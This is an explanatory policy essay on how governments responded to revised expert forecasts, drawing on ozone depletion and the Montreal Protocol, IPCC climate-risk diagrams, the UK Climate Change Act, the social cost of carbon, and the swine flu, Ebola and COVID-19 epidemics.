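Ozone is a gas that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that begins about 12 km up. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of it. CFCs are so stable that they break up only in the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light releases their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

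$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \to ClO + O_2}, \qquad \mathrm{ClO + O \to Cl + O_2}.$$

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can start the cycle again. In the talk *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, the American government scientist Albritton said that one chlorine fragment can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept releasing CFCs at about the current rate. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) gives the first two estimates, and the chronology in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* gives the other two.

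| Academy report | Eventual ozone loss | Change from the previous estimate | US and international policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | – | US bans CFCs in most spray cans (1978) |
| 1979 | 16.5% | +9 points | US considers limiting production (1980), then drops the idea |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% | −9.5 points | No new US controls |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% | −4 points | Vienna Convention, without controls (1985) |

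(The changes use the middle of each range.)

The estimates changed because chemists remeasured the speed of a few reactions. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere sits in compounds that don't destroy ozone, such as hydrogen chloride. A molecular fragment called hydroxyl frees the chlorine, so the predicted ozone loss depends on how much hydroxyl there is. In 1977 Carleton Howard and Kenneth Evenson found that a reaction producing hydroxyl ran dozens of times faster than chemists had assumed. This implied more hydroxyl and therefore more free chlorine, and the Academy's estimate doubled. By 1982, other measurements had shown that hydroxyl disappears from the lower stratosphere faster than chemists had thought, which brought the estimate back down. The 1984 cut followed further revisions to the reaction rates.

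Each panel put the newest reaction rates into the models and published the result, so the revisions don't look like experts slowly catching up with their evidence. Fitting Nordhaus's regression to the three revisions, with the constant set to zero, gives a $\lambda$ of about −0.28, which suggests that revisions tend to partly reverse. With only two pairs of revisions, the standard error is about 0.7, so the estimate is very weak evidence, but it doesn't support extrapolating from past revisions.

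The size of the changes shouldn't have been surprising either, because the 1976 panel had put the likely loss between about 2% and 20%, and all three later estimates fell inside that range. Jacobs also mentions a British government report from around the time of the 1979 estimate, according to which scientists understood ozone depletion too poorly for such figures to mean much.

### What each rule would have advised in 1984

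Suppose an American official had to decide in early 1984 whether to go beyond the spray-can ban and restrict CFCs in refrigerators, foam and solvents. Since 1977, the Clean Air Act had allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to do this without waiting for measured damage, if it could reasonably expect harm to the ozone layer and so to public health.

An official who followed the direction of revisions would have restricted nothing and might have lifted the ban, since the estimate had fallen twice. Extrapolating more carefully would not have helped her. If she had borrowed the $\lambda$ of 0.5 that fits average economic growth forecasts, her corrected forecast would have been

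$$3 + (-4) \times \frac{0.5}{1-0.5} = -1\%,$$

meaning that CFCs would slightly thicken the ozone layer. The same formula would have given her 25.5% in 1979, so she would have swung from alarm to complacency in five years because of a few laboratory measurements.

The latest forecast level was not alarming either. By a common rule of thumb, each 1% loss of ozone lets through about 2% more damaging ultraviolet light, so a 3% loss would mean about 6% more. That would cause more skin cancers, but a 3% loss was less than half the 7.5% forecast before the spray-can ban, and replacing CFCs in refrigerators would cost much more than replacing them in deodorants. An official who followed the level would probably have kept the ban and added no further restrictions, which is roughly what the United States did.

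Both rules used a number calculated for constant emissions. That assumption was roughly accurate for a while. Albritton recounts that CFC production rose rapidly from 1960 to 1974, then levelled off and dipped slightly until about 1983, partly because of the American ban, so it seemed the problem might solve itself. But production then began growing by several per cent a year, and at 3% a year emissions double in about 23 years.

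Ozone loss could also rise faster than chlorine levels. In November 1984, nine months after the Academy's lowest estimate of ozone loss, Michael Prather, Michael McElroy and Steven Wofsy calculated that the loss would accelerate sharply if stratospheric chlorine ever exceeded the nitrogen compounds that help to bind it. Harold Schiff, who had chaired the Academy's 1979 panel, discussed the problem in the same issue of *Nature*, in *Atmospheric chemistry* (Schiff, 1984), under the heading "Ozone fears revisited".

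The official's best argument for acting in 1984 would have been the size of past revisions, whether up or down. The three revisions were typically about 8 percentage points. If the next one was equally likely to go up or down and followed a bell curve, the next estimate still had a nearly 30% chance of exceeding the 7.5% of 1976. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century, so a government that waited for that estimate couldn't remove what the world had released in the meantime.

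None of this would have led her to expect the 40% springtime loss of ozone that a British team led by Joe Farman detected over Antarctica in October 1984 and published in May 1985. The Academy's estimates had left out the cause. In the extreme cold of the polar winter, clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on their particles release chlorine that the models treated as inactive. In June 1986, two research groups proposed explanations involving these clouds. A run of revisions can show that forecasters are slow to use what they know, but it can't show that their model lacks a mechanism.

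### The Montreal Protocol

Two months before Farman's paper appeared, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and exchanging information. They had failed to agree on controls, but in September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from about 1990 and cut it to 80% of that level by 1994 and to 50% by 1999. It also covered three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. They destroy ozone about ten times as fast as chlorine compounds do.

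It would be natural to suppose that the forecasts had turned upwards in between. In the figure closest to the Academy's, they had not. Albritton says that the negotiators' scientific advisers expected the world to lose at most about 2% of its ozone over 75 years if it froze emissions, which is no higher than the Academy's last range. (The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the Academy's was for the eventual loss, and the advisers' assumed that carbon dioxide and methane would keep rising and offset part of the damage.)

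By his account, the negotiators were persuaded mostly by other forecasts from the same models. If CFC emissions kept growing by 3% a year, ozone loss would reach about 10% in less than 75 years. Even with a freeze, the loss would be 4% at 40° north, the latitude of New York and Madrid, and as much as 7% at 60° north, well outside natural variation. The upper stratosphere might lose a quarter of its ozone and cool by about 5 °C, with unknown effects on its winds. Because the chemicals last so long, a modest cut soon would do more good than a drastic one later.

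The scientists kept the Antarctic hole out of this case because they did not yet agree on its cause. They also disagreed about the global measurements. One group thought satellite and ground readings showed ozone falling about as the theory predicted, and even faster at high latitudes. The other pointed to drifting satellite sensors, dust from the 1982 eruption of El Chichón, and a record of only six or seven years. So governments acted on predictions before anyone could be sure they had observed the effect.

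The hole probably still affected the politics, because governments resumed talks in December 1986, a year and a half after the world had learned of it. But policymakers also have to weigh forecast damage against the cost of acting, and that cost had fallen at least as visibly as the forecast of damage had changed. In June 1986 CFC manufacturers suggested that they could make safe substitutes if the price was high enough, and that September the largest of them, DuPont, and a major industry group supported limits. The American negotiators first proposed a 95% cut, then retreated to 50% in April 1987 under pressure from senior officials.

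Limiting CFCs was a good decision. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues used models that included polar chemistry to simulate a world in which CFC emissions had kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world lost about 17% of its ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065.

### Reviews on a fixed timetable

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators expected their forecasts to change, so they scheduled reassessments in the treaty. Starting in 1990 and at least every four years after that, the parties must reassess the controls against current science, technology and economics, and convene expert panels at least a year beforehand. They can speed up cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers through an *adjustment*, which binds every party after six months without new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which each country has to ratify.

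This separates the decision of when to reconsider from what to conclude, which governments often mix up. The timetable requires governments to review the evidence whether the forecast has risen or fallen, so alarming or reassuring newspaper stories don't have to set the agenda. A government can also agree to a moderate cut today, knowing that it won't have to start from nothing if the forecast worsens.

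In 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists found that ozone had already thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1990 to end production of CFCs in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

Later news was sometimes better. The 1994 assessment had projected ozone losses by extending the downward trend of the 1980s in a straight line. Actual losses were smaller, according to a summary of the 1998 assessment by NOAA, the US government's atmospheric research agency.

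| Region and season | Loss since 1979, projected by extending the trend | Loss since 1979, measured in 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Northern mid-latitudes, winter and spring | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| Northern mid-latitudes, summer and autumn | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Southern mid-latitudes, all year | 7.2% | 5.0% |

Extending the trend failed because chlorine was building up more slowly than before and volcanic particles had probably exaggerated the ozone decline in the 1980s. The assessment also lowered its estimate of how strongly methyl bromide, a pesticide, destroys ozone, from 0.6 to 0.4 on a scale where the most common CFC scores 1.

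In 1997, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out methyl bromide in rich countries by 2005. They kept that date despite the lower estimate of the chemical's ozone depletion potential, though they exempted some uses. Basing policy on the level of the estimate can justify this decision, because at 0.4 methyl bromide was still a strong ozone-destroyer, and the 1998 assessment projected that the ozone layer would be most vulnerable in the coming decades.

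### More risk at each degree

Successive versions of the IPCC's "burning embers" diagram show how experts' judgement of climate risk has changed. In 2001 the IPCC sorted the dangers of warming into five *reasons for concern*: threats to unique systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total global damage, and "large-scale singular events" such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Each has a vertical bar plotted against temperature. As warming increases, the bar's colour changes from white (undetectable risk) through yellow (moderate) to red (high) and, in later versions, purple (very high).

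In *Burning Embers*, Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues traced the diagram through successive reports and found that the risk at a given temperature had generally risen each time, with the largest change for large-scale singular events. The table also uses figures from *Reasons for concern*, an explanation by the Met Office, the UK's weather service.

| IPCC report | Warming at which the risk becomes high | Warming at which it becomes very high |
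|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About 5.5 °C | Not assessed |
| 2014 | 1.6 to 3.6 °C | Not assessed |
| 2018 (special report on 1.5 °C) | Below 2 °C | Above 5 °C |
| 2022 | 1.5 to 2.5 °C | 2.5 to 4 °C |

In one comparison cited by Zommers and colleagues, the average boundary between moderate and high risk across the five bars fell from 2.85 °C in the 2001 report to 1.5 °C in the next report, in 2007.

Part of this change may come from how the IPCC draws the diagram. The 2001 report used broad temperature bands, and the 2014 report counted a risk as detectable only if scientists could attribute the harm to climate change. Only two of the nineteen people who wrote the relevant chapter in 2007 had also worked on the previous version. But definitions don't account for most of the change. *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues,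 2025) collected every such diagram in a database. Between the 2014 and 2022 assessments, better estimates of past warming would have shifted the temperatures by only 0.08 °C, whereas several boundaries moved by roughly 1 °C, which the IPCC attributed to new evidence.

Estimates of climate risk rose partly because scientists learned that ice sheets had shrunk considerably during the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was no more than 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Later observations suggested that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet might already be becoming unstable. The estimated range for climate sensitivity was the same in 2013 as in 1979, so the risk estimates rose mostly because scientists learned more about the effects of a given amount of warming, and much less because they expected carbon dioxide to cause more warming.

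Extrapolating from past revisions could mislead, because not every temperature boundary kept falling. The boundaries for unique systems and for the distribution of harm stayed relatively stable across several reports. The 2014 report placed the risk from extreme weather at slightly higher temperatures than the 2007 report had. For large-scale singular events, the boundary for high risk barely moved between 2018 and 2022, although the one for very high risk fell a long way. An official who extrapolated the average drop from 2001 to 2007 would have expected the next report to put the start of high risk at 0.15 °C, which the world had already passed.

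For two decades, the IPCC's judgements of risk were more often too low than too high, measured against its own later reports. This gives governments some reason to plan for slightly more harm at each temperature than the latest risk diagram shows, but little basis for deciding how much more, because there have been only a handful of reports and one discovery about ice sheets may have moved several of the diagram's bars.

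### Less warming expected

Over the same years, forecasts of the warming itself fell. Climate Action Tracker, a research consortium that evaluates national policies, estimated in 2015 that the policies then in force would lead to about 3.6 °C of warming by 2100. Its estimate in late 2025 was about 2.6 °C. Some of the difference comes from new laws, and some from solar power growing far faster than energy agencies had projected.

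The two forecasts would lead an official who follows the direction of forecast revisions to opposite policies. She would conclude from the expected temperature that the danger is receding and she can slow down, but from the burning embers diagram that it is growing and she should speed up. She can defend either choice as "following the science".

A lawmaker needs to know the risk at the temperature she should expect, which depends on both the warming forecast and the assessed risk at each level of warming. In 2015, expected warming was 3.6 °C, at the very top of the range over which the IPCC thought the risk of large-scale singular events would turn from moderate to high. In 2025, it was 2.6 °C, just inside the range over which the IPCC thought the risk would turn from high to very high. Expected warming had fallen by a degree, but the assessed risk in this category was about the same or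 slightly worse. The comparison is rough, because the IPCC didn't specify in its 2014 report where very high risk would begin, but it shows how much the choice of forecast matters.

The lower temperature forecast also depends on governments keeping the policies that brought it down, so it is not a reason to drop those policies.

### The United Nations review of the 2 °C goal

In 2010, at a conference in Cancún, governments adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2 °C and promised to review whether it was strict enough. They agreed to consider strengthening the goal, in particular to 1.5 °C, but made no provision for weakening it. Small island states, which rising seas threaten most, had pressed for the lower figure.

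The review ran from 2013 to 2015 and centred on meetings where more than 70 experts, many of whom had helped write the IPCC's new report, answered negotiators' questions directly. In their final report, the organisers rejected the idea that 2 °C was a "guardrail" below which the world would be safe. They recommended treating it as an upper limit that governments should defend stringently, and noted that less warming would be preferable. They were more cautious about 1.5 °C because the science was less robust, but thought governments should aim as far below 2 °C as possible.

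That conclusion rested mainly on the current evidence about the level of risk at 2 °C, which the experts thought was already high for several of the reasons for concern. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 then committed governments to holding warming "well below 2 °C" and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Governments also asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 °C to fill the knowledge gap the review had identified. That report appeared in 2018 and soon influenced British law.

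### A law that waits for new science

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 sets a legally binding target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, relative to 1990. Under section 2, the responsible minister may amend the percentage only if "significant developments" in scientific knowledge about climate change, or in European or international law or policy, make a change appropriate. There is a further exception for bringing new gases, or aviation and shipping, into the target. The minister must also obtain advice from the independent Committee on Climate Change, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the change.

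Under subsection (3), science counts as a development for the first amendment only if it has emerged since Parliament passed the Act. For any later amendment, it must be newer than the evidence behind the previous change. The government's explanatory notes on *Section 2* give a new climate treaty as an example of a development in law.

The drafters in effect made any change to the target depend on revisions. A minister who believes the target is wrong given everything scientists know can move it only if something has changed since it was set. This is right if the original target already reflected the evidence of the time, as a good forecast would, because that evidence is then no reason to move it. The rule also keeps a new minister from reopening the question merely because she weighs the same facts differently, which makes the target more credible to companies planning power stations.

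This rule has the same weakness as following the level, because it relies on the experts having moved far enough in the first place. If the evidence in 2008 had justified a 90% target and a cautious committee had recommended 80%, nothing published before the Act could later have counted as a reason to correct the mistake. In practice a minister would probably find some newer study to point to, since the Act's test is only how things appear to her. The condition also allows changes in both directions, so a minister could use it to lower the target if scientists came to think that climate change was less dangerous.

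The UK's target for cutting emissions has gone up each time it has been revised. The government's 2007 draft bill set it at 60%, as the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution had recommended in 2000. In October 2008 the Committee on Climate Change, then still a provisional body, advised raising it to 80%, arguing that the dangers now looked greater than they had in 2000. Parliament wrote 80% into the Climate Change Act that November.

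Ministers used section 2 to raise the target in June 2019. *The Climate Change Act 2008 (2050 Target Amendment) Order 2019* replaces "80%" with "100%", so by 2050 the country must remove as much greenhouse gas as it emits. The order uses the Act's wording, that the minister considers there have been significant developments in scientific knowledge since the Act, but doesn't list any. Sophie Wilkinson, writing in the *Law Gazette*, attributes the change to the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C, climate protests, and the Committee's advice of May 2019.

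The Paris Agreement and lower costs would also have been good reasons to raise the target. Section 2 would have let the minister cite the agreement as a development in international law. The Committee had also concluded that the country could now reach net zero for 1 to 2% of national income a year, about what Parliament in 2008 had expected an 80% cut to cost, because technologies such as wind power and batteries had become much cheaper. But section 2 does not let ministers raise or lower the target only because the cost of meeting it has changed.

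### The Act in 2026

The second half of that restriction has become the centre of British climate politics. When the Act passed in 2008, hardly any members of parliament voted against it. In October 2025 the Conservatives, now the largest opposition party, promised to repeal it if they won the next election. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics criticised their leader Kemi Badenoch's reasons for this in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (2025).

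The Act still requires the government to set a *carbon budget*, a cap on total emissions, for each five-year period. In the written statement *Tuesday 2nd June 2026*, energy secretary Miliband (2026) set the seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, at the equivalent of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 87% below the 1990 level. The House of Commons approved it on 24 June by 329 votes to 93. Every Conservative and Reform UK member who voted opposed it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) describes Reform UK as a major force in British politics with policies opposed to net zero. On 23 June, the House of Lords had passed a motion regretting the order by 61 votes to 60, as UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records. Such a motion expresses disapproval but doesn't block the order.

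On 27 November the Conservatives went further. Self (2026), in *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR*, reported that every candidate at the next election, including sitting members, will have to sign a commitment to repeal the Act and, with it, the net zero target. The party's *Candidates Covenant* requires them to acknowledge that reaching the target would either make people markedly poorer or cost the state more than it can afford, and that postponing individual carbon budgets would not be enough.

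Neither side is arguing about a revised forecast of climate change. Badenoch said the country does need to do something about climate change. The Lords' motion objected to higher energy prices, fewer livestock and the loss of industry to countries with dirtier energy. In the Commons debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief (2026), the minister Katie White called the new budget "science-led" but argued mainly that staying on the path to net zero would bring larger benefits than abandoning it. Paul (2026) reported in *Cop out?* that the cost of living had displaced the environment as a concern for British voters and many of their politicians.

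Section 2 doesn't recognise costs as a reason to change the 2050 target, so ministers can't lawfully lower the target a little by order to satisfy opponents who object to the cost. Those opponents have to persuade Parliament to change or abolish the law. Ministers have more freedom with carbon budgets, which they may alter if the basis for the earlier decision has changed significantly. If the Act had let new evidence on costs move the 2050 target in either direction, a review might have dealt with some of this disagreement. But it would also have given every government that disliked the target an easy excuse to weaken it.

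### The price of a tonne of carbon

The United States has tried to express climate harm as a single number, the *social cost of carbon*, which is the total damage, in today's dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Agencies use it to decide whether a rule, such as one on car engines, is worth its cost, so a revised estimate can change policy almost automatically.

Published estimates of the social cost of carbon have risen steeply. The economist Richard Tol combined thousands of them in *Social cost of carbon estimates have increased over time* (2023), adjusting for inflation and year of emission. Over about ten years, the typical estimate rose a little more than fourfold, from \$9 to \$40 a tonne when researchers discounted future damage heavily and from \$122 to \$525 when they discounted it lightly. (Discounting counts damage for less the further in the future it occurs.)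 Tol found that estimates rose as knowledge of climate change grew.

In those figures, the choice of discount rate makes a thirteenfold difference, three times the difference made by a decade of research. No experiment can settle how much people today should care about people in 2150, so two officials can accept the same studies and reach very different prices.

Official American values show what this can lead to.

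| Date | Value per tonne | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| End of the Obama administration | About \$50 | Worldwide damage, discounted at 3% a year |
| First Trump administration | \$1 to \$7 | Counted only damage within the United States, and added a 7% discount rate |
| 2021, Biden administration | \$51 | Restored the earlier method |
| 2023, EPA under Biden | \$190 | Newer damage studies, and a 2% discount rate |
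| 2025, second Trump administration | None | Withdrew the estimates and told agencies to avoid using them where the law allows |

Most of these swings came from decisions about whose losses to count and how much weight to give the future. In one case we can isolate the part due to research, because both Biden-era documents also gave a value at a 2.5% discount rate. That value rose 58%, from \$76 in 2021 to \$120 in 2023, while the headline figure nearly quadrupled. The comparison is imperfect because the EPA also changed how it applies the discount rate over long periods.

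The official values have undergone large revisions that tend to reverse, but using that pattern to predict a higher figure from the next administration than the last one published would be a forecast about elections, not climate damage. To track estimates of the damage, it would be better to hold the discount rate and the list of countries counted constant, and then look at how the research has changed. Tol's series suggest that the estimates have mostly risen, but they can't show whether the next one will be higher. The studies come from different teams using different models, and researchers who expected a high number may have been quicker to publish one.

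## How did governments treat changing estimates in pandemics?

In an epidemic, cases can double within days, so governments often have to act before anyone can check the latest estimate. Climate panels revise their estimates over years, which gives governments time for treaties and scheduled reviews.

### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 the CDC, the US public health agency, identified swine flu in four recruits at Fort Dix, a New Jersey army base. One of them had died. Experts believed that a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the new virus, but doctors found no other human outbreak anywhere. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study for a later health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) traced how the government went from these findings to a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

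| 1976 | What officials were hearing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most of the CDC's vaccine advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2–20% | Advisers agree that production should start |
| 13 March | The CDC's director, David Sencer, writes of a "strong possibility" | He proposes vaccinating everybody |
| 15 March | The health secretary writes that the virus will kill a million Americans | He tells the budget office to expect a request for money |
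| 24 March | Experts at the White House raise no objection | President Ford asks Congress for \$135 million |
| 15 April | No new outbreak | Ford signs the funding into law |
| 22 June | No new outbreak | Advisers reaffirm mass vaccination |
| 19 July | A pandemic is "possible", with probability "unknown" | Ford decides to continue |
| 1 October | No new outbreak | Vaccination begins |
| 16 December | One isolated case, and reports of paralysis after vaccination | The government suspends the programme |

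The alarm grew fastest between 10 and 15 March, although no new evidence had arrived. Each official who passed the message on left out some of the doubt, until a chance that most advisers put at 20% or less was being presented as a certainty. The advisers were also thinking mainly about whether the virus would spread, but a repeat of 1918 required it to be exceptionally deadly as well. If each had an independent 20% chance, the chance of both was 4%. An official who followed the direction of the warnings would have reacted to revisions that came entirely from retelling.

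After March the probability should have fallen. Suppose it started at 10%, and that a virus on its way to causing a pandemic had a 70% chance of showing up somewhere by July. When it didn't show up, the probability should have dropped to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9} = 3.2\%.$$

In 1976, most specialists felt that the odds of a swine flu pandemic were dropping week by week. But when President Ford asked in July whether anything had changed, his top health official, Theodore Cooper, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that an unknown probability cannot fall, so Ford had no forecast level to compare with the programme's cost and no revision to respond to.

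The scientists had kept numbers from him on purpose, because they thought it unprofessional to state odds that they couldn't derive from laboratory evidence. Some of them did give estimates anonymously for an academic study. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) used a 10% chance of an epidemic and estimated that one could cost the country more than \$6 billion. That makes the expected loss about \$600 million, so in March the \$135 million programme was worth funding even if it prevented only half of the damage. At 3.2% the expected loss is about \$190 million, and preventing half of it would no longer cover the programme's cost. (By late July, though, manufacturers had already made 100 million doses, so much of the cost was no longer avoidable.)

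A government that followed the forecast level would therefore have made the vaccine in the spring, but by the summer it would have had doubts about giving it. Schoenbaum and colleagues concluded that offering it to everyone was not the best use of money, but that vaccinating people aged 25 and over would be worth the cost if more than 59% of them accepted. In August a Gallup poll found that 53% of Americans intended to get the shot. Schoenbaum's study appeared on 30 September, the day before vaccination began.

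### Alexander's question

Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, was one of the advisers who met on 10 March. According to a *New York Times* reporter who was there, Alexander asked at what point in the progress of the preparations and the disease the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

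In the 1976 swine flu program, vaccine production and vaccination had different deadlines. Manufacturers had about two weeks to buy the eggs they needed to grow the vaccine, but nobody had to decide on injections until the doses were ready. CDC director David Sencer proposed making both decisions by the earlier deadline. Once President Ford had announced a plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child", stopping would have meant reversing it in public.

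The CDC had a strong argument against waiting. In June its staff estimated that a pandemic strain would be widespread in less than two months, that vaccinating the country would take two to three months, and that each injection would take two weeks to work. Sceptical state officials replied that in a real emergency they could vaccinate everyone in six weeks. Even at that pace, most people would have become immune only at about the time the virus was widespread. Alexander's best reply was that the most lethal wave of 1918 had followed a milder one, so a stockpile could still reduce the harm from later waves. Whether to wait therefore depended mainly on how fast the virus would spread and how fast nurses could vaccinate people, and a more precise probability of a pandemic would not have resolved either question.

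In their chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have proposed an automatic trigger, such as a second verified outbreak of a given size. They would prefer experts to give probabilities, but they recommend Alexander's question as the next best option because it makes people who dislike numbers state what would change their minds. Congress's auditors had recommended reviewing such programmes at fixed points. Sencer objected that the government had reviewed this one in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg answer that the reviewers in June and July had little to work with because nobody had written down in March what the plan assumed.

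New York City independently came close to adopting Alexander's trigger. Its health officials drew up plans and took the federal money, but put off an energetic campaign until there were signs of a pandemic. The city vaccinated about 10% of adults, while Delaware vaccinated about 80%.

The programme ended because doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. The estimated risk from vaccination was about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying 1 in 2 million, so the 40 million vaccinations would have led to roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. Such risks would have been minor during a pandemic, but by December hardly anyone expected one.

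### Ebola, 2014

In September 2014, when an Ebola epidemic was growing quickly in West Africa, the CDC report *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported ones, if nobody stepped up the response and people didn't change their behaviour.

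Like the IEA's solar projections, the 1.4 million figure was a scenario rather than a forecast, because it did not allow for how people would probably respond. In another scenario in the same report, health workers had safely isolated about 70% of patients by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. Meltzer and colleagues thought the higher figures would become very unlikely as governments carried out measures they had already announced.

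Anyone who wanted a forecast had to weigh the scenarios by their probability, which the report didn't give. Suppose the response had a 95% chance of holding the epidemic to 30,000 cases and a 5% chance of failing completely. The expected number would be

$$0.95 \times 30{,}000 + 0.05 \times 1{,}400{,}000 = 98{,}500.$$

The estimate of 98,500 cases is about a fourteenth of the headline figure of 1.4 million, but most of it comes from the small chance of failure. A government that followed the forecast level would have had good reason to act on that estimate without believing that 1.4 million people would fall ill.

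| | Projected with no further action | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 31 October 2014 | 23,000 | 6,525 |
| Liberia, 27 December 2014 | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone, 27 December 2014 | 7,600 | 9,409 |

The October row comes from Washington and Meltzer's *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (2015), and the December rows from CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015). The response explains only part of the gap for Liberia. Washington and Meltzer estimated that treatment units and safer care in the community together prevented about 9,100 cases between 23 September and 31 October, a little over half of the gap of about 16,500. Some of the rest may reflect changes in behaviour before 23 September. Liberia's weekly cases had already peaked in mid-September, before the CDC published the scenario. Sierra Leone had more cases than projected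 despite the response, so a scenario without further action isn't an upper limit.

The model's main flaw was probably its assumption of steady exponential growth. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) found that local outbreaks usually slowed after a few rounds of infection, partly because Ebola spreads mostly within families and frightened people took precautions. Most models overestimated the epidemic, which ended with 28,610 cases. Chowell and colleagues recommend treating any early projection more than a few weeks ahead as a scenario. Meltzer and colleagues had suggested projecting no more than about three months ahead, but their most quoted figure was for a date nearly five months after their last data.

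President Obama asked Congress for \$6.18 billion on 5 November, and on 16 December he signed a bill providing \$5.41 billion. If cases had kept doubling every 20 days, as in the scenario, they would have grown about 16-fold between the CDC's report and the signing. Instead, new cases in Liberia fell from about 600 a week in September to between 100 and 150 by the end of December. Sierra Leone still had about 500 a week, down from a peak of 750 in November, and cases in Guinea were rising. A government that followed the direction would have cut its help to Liberia and Sierra Leone and increased it to Guinea, while one that followed the level would have kept helping all three, because a few hundred cases a week could start growing again if countries stopped isolating patients.

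What Congress chose to fund matters more than how late it acted. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2015 Funding to Counter Ebola and the Islamic State (IS)* shows that legislators approved \$5.41 billion for immediate needs, more than the \$4.64 billion Obama had requested, but refused the entire \$1.54 billion contingency fund, which the government could have held back or spent as the outlook changed. Much of the rest was still useful with fewer cases, because it went to vaccine trials, American hospitals and disease surveillance in other countries, and the CDC had until 2019 to spend its share.

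The scenario did help to start the response. In *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of its own role, the CDC credits the model with increasing the speed and scale of the international effort, and Chowell and colleagues agree that such dire estimates were probably a catalyst. But people may remember a scenario as a failed forecast and take the next warning less seriously, much as they can lose trust in experts who reverse their advice.

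### Britain, March 2020

An epidemic's *doubling time*, the time cases take to double, determined how long Britain had before COVID-19 filled its hospitals. Cases grow tenfold in 20 days if they double every six days, and in 12 days if they double every three and a half.

| 2020 | Estimate by SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Doubling every 5–6 days | Government advises people to avoid non-essential contact |
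| 18 March | Doubling every 5–7 days | Government announces school closures |
| 23 March | Intensive-care patients doubling every 3–4 days | Prime minister orders people to stay at home |

SAGE's range widened slightly upwards on 18 March and then dropped sharply on 23 March, the day the government announced the lockdown. Anyone waiting for the estimate to show a direction would have waited until that day. Even then, the new figure described how fast the virus had been spreading in early March, because it drew on intensive care admissions, which come well over a week after infection.

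An earlier warning came on 13 March, when SAGE concluded that Britain had more cases than expected because the data for its models were arriving five to seven days late (*SAGE 15 minutes*, 2020). Data that old understate the number of cases by a factor of about 2 if cases double every six days, and by a factor of between 2.7 and 4 if they double every three and a half days. SAGE still judged that the epidemic was on broadly the same trajectory.

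At least one adviser had a shorter estimate than the group. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who attended SAGE, said on 17 March that his new baseline was 4.3 days (Peston, 2020, *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?*). The next day SAGE still considered 5–7 days reasonable, a range that excluded his figure. This fits the wider pattern of groups revising more slowly than some of their members, though a single case can't show why. The public learned of the 3–4 day figure on 27 March, from the minister Michael Gove.

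A policy based on the level of the estimates would not have led to much faster action. On 18 March SAGE put Britain two to four weeks behind Italy, which had announced its national lockdown on 9 March. An official who copied Italy's timing would have chosen a date between 23 March and 6 April. The better reason to act sooner was that locking down too late risked much more harm than locking down too early. If the doubling time was really six days, an early lockdown would have caused about a week of unnecessary disruption. If it was three and a half days, each week of delay multiplied infections by four.

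The UK's official COVID-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, described the response of the UK's governments as "too little, too late" in its November 2025 report. It cited modelling that estimated a lockdown on 16 March 2020 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, and concluded that earlier voluntary measures might have made a lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The estimate of deaths depends on the model's assumptions, including how much people had already changed their behaviour before the actual lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that advisers on preparedness had too little freedom to dissent and that groupthink often undermined their advice.

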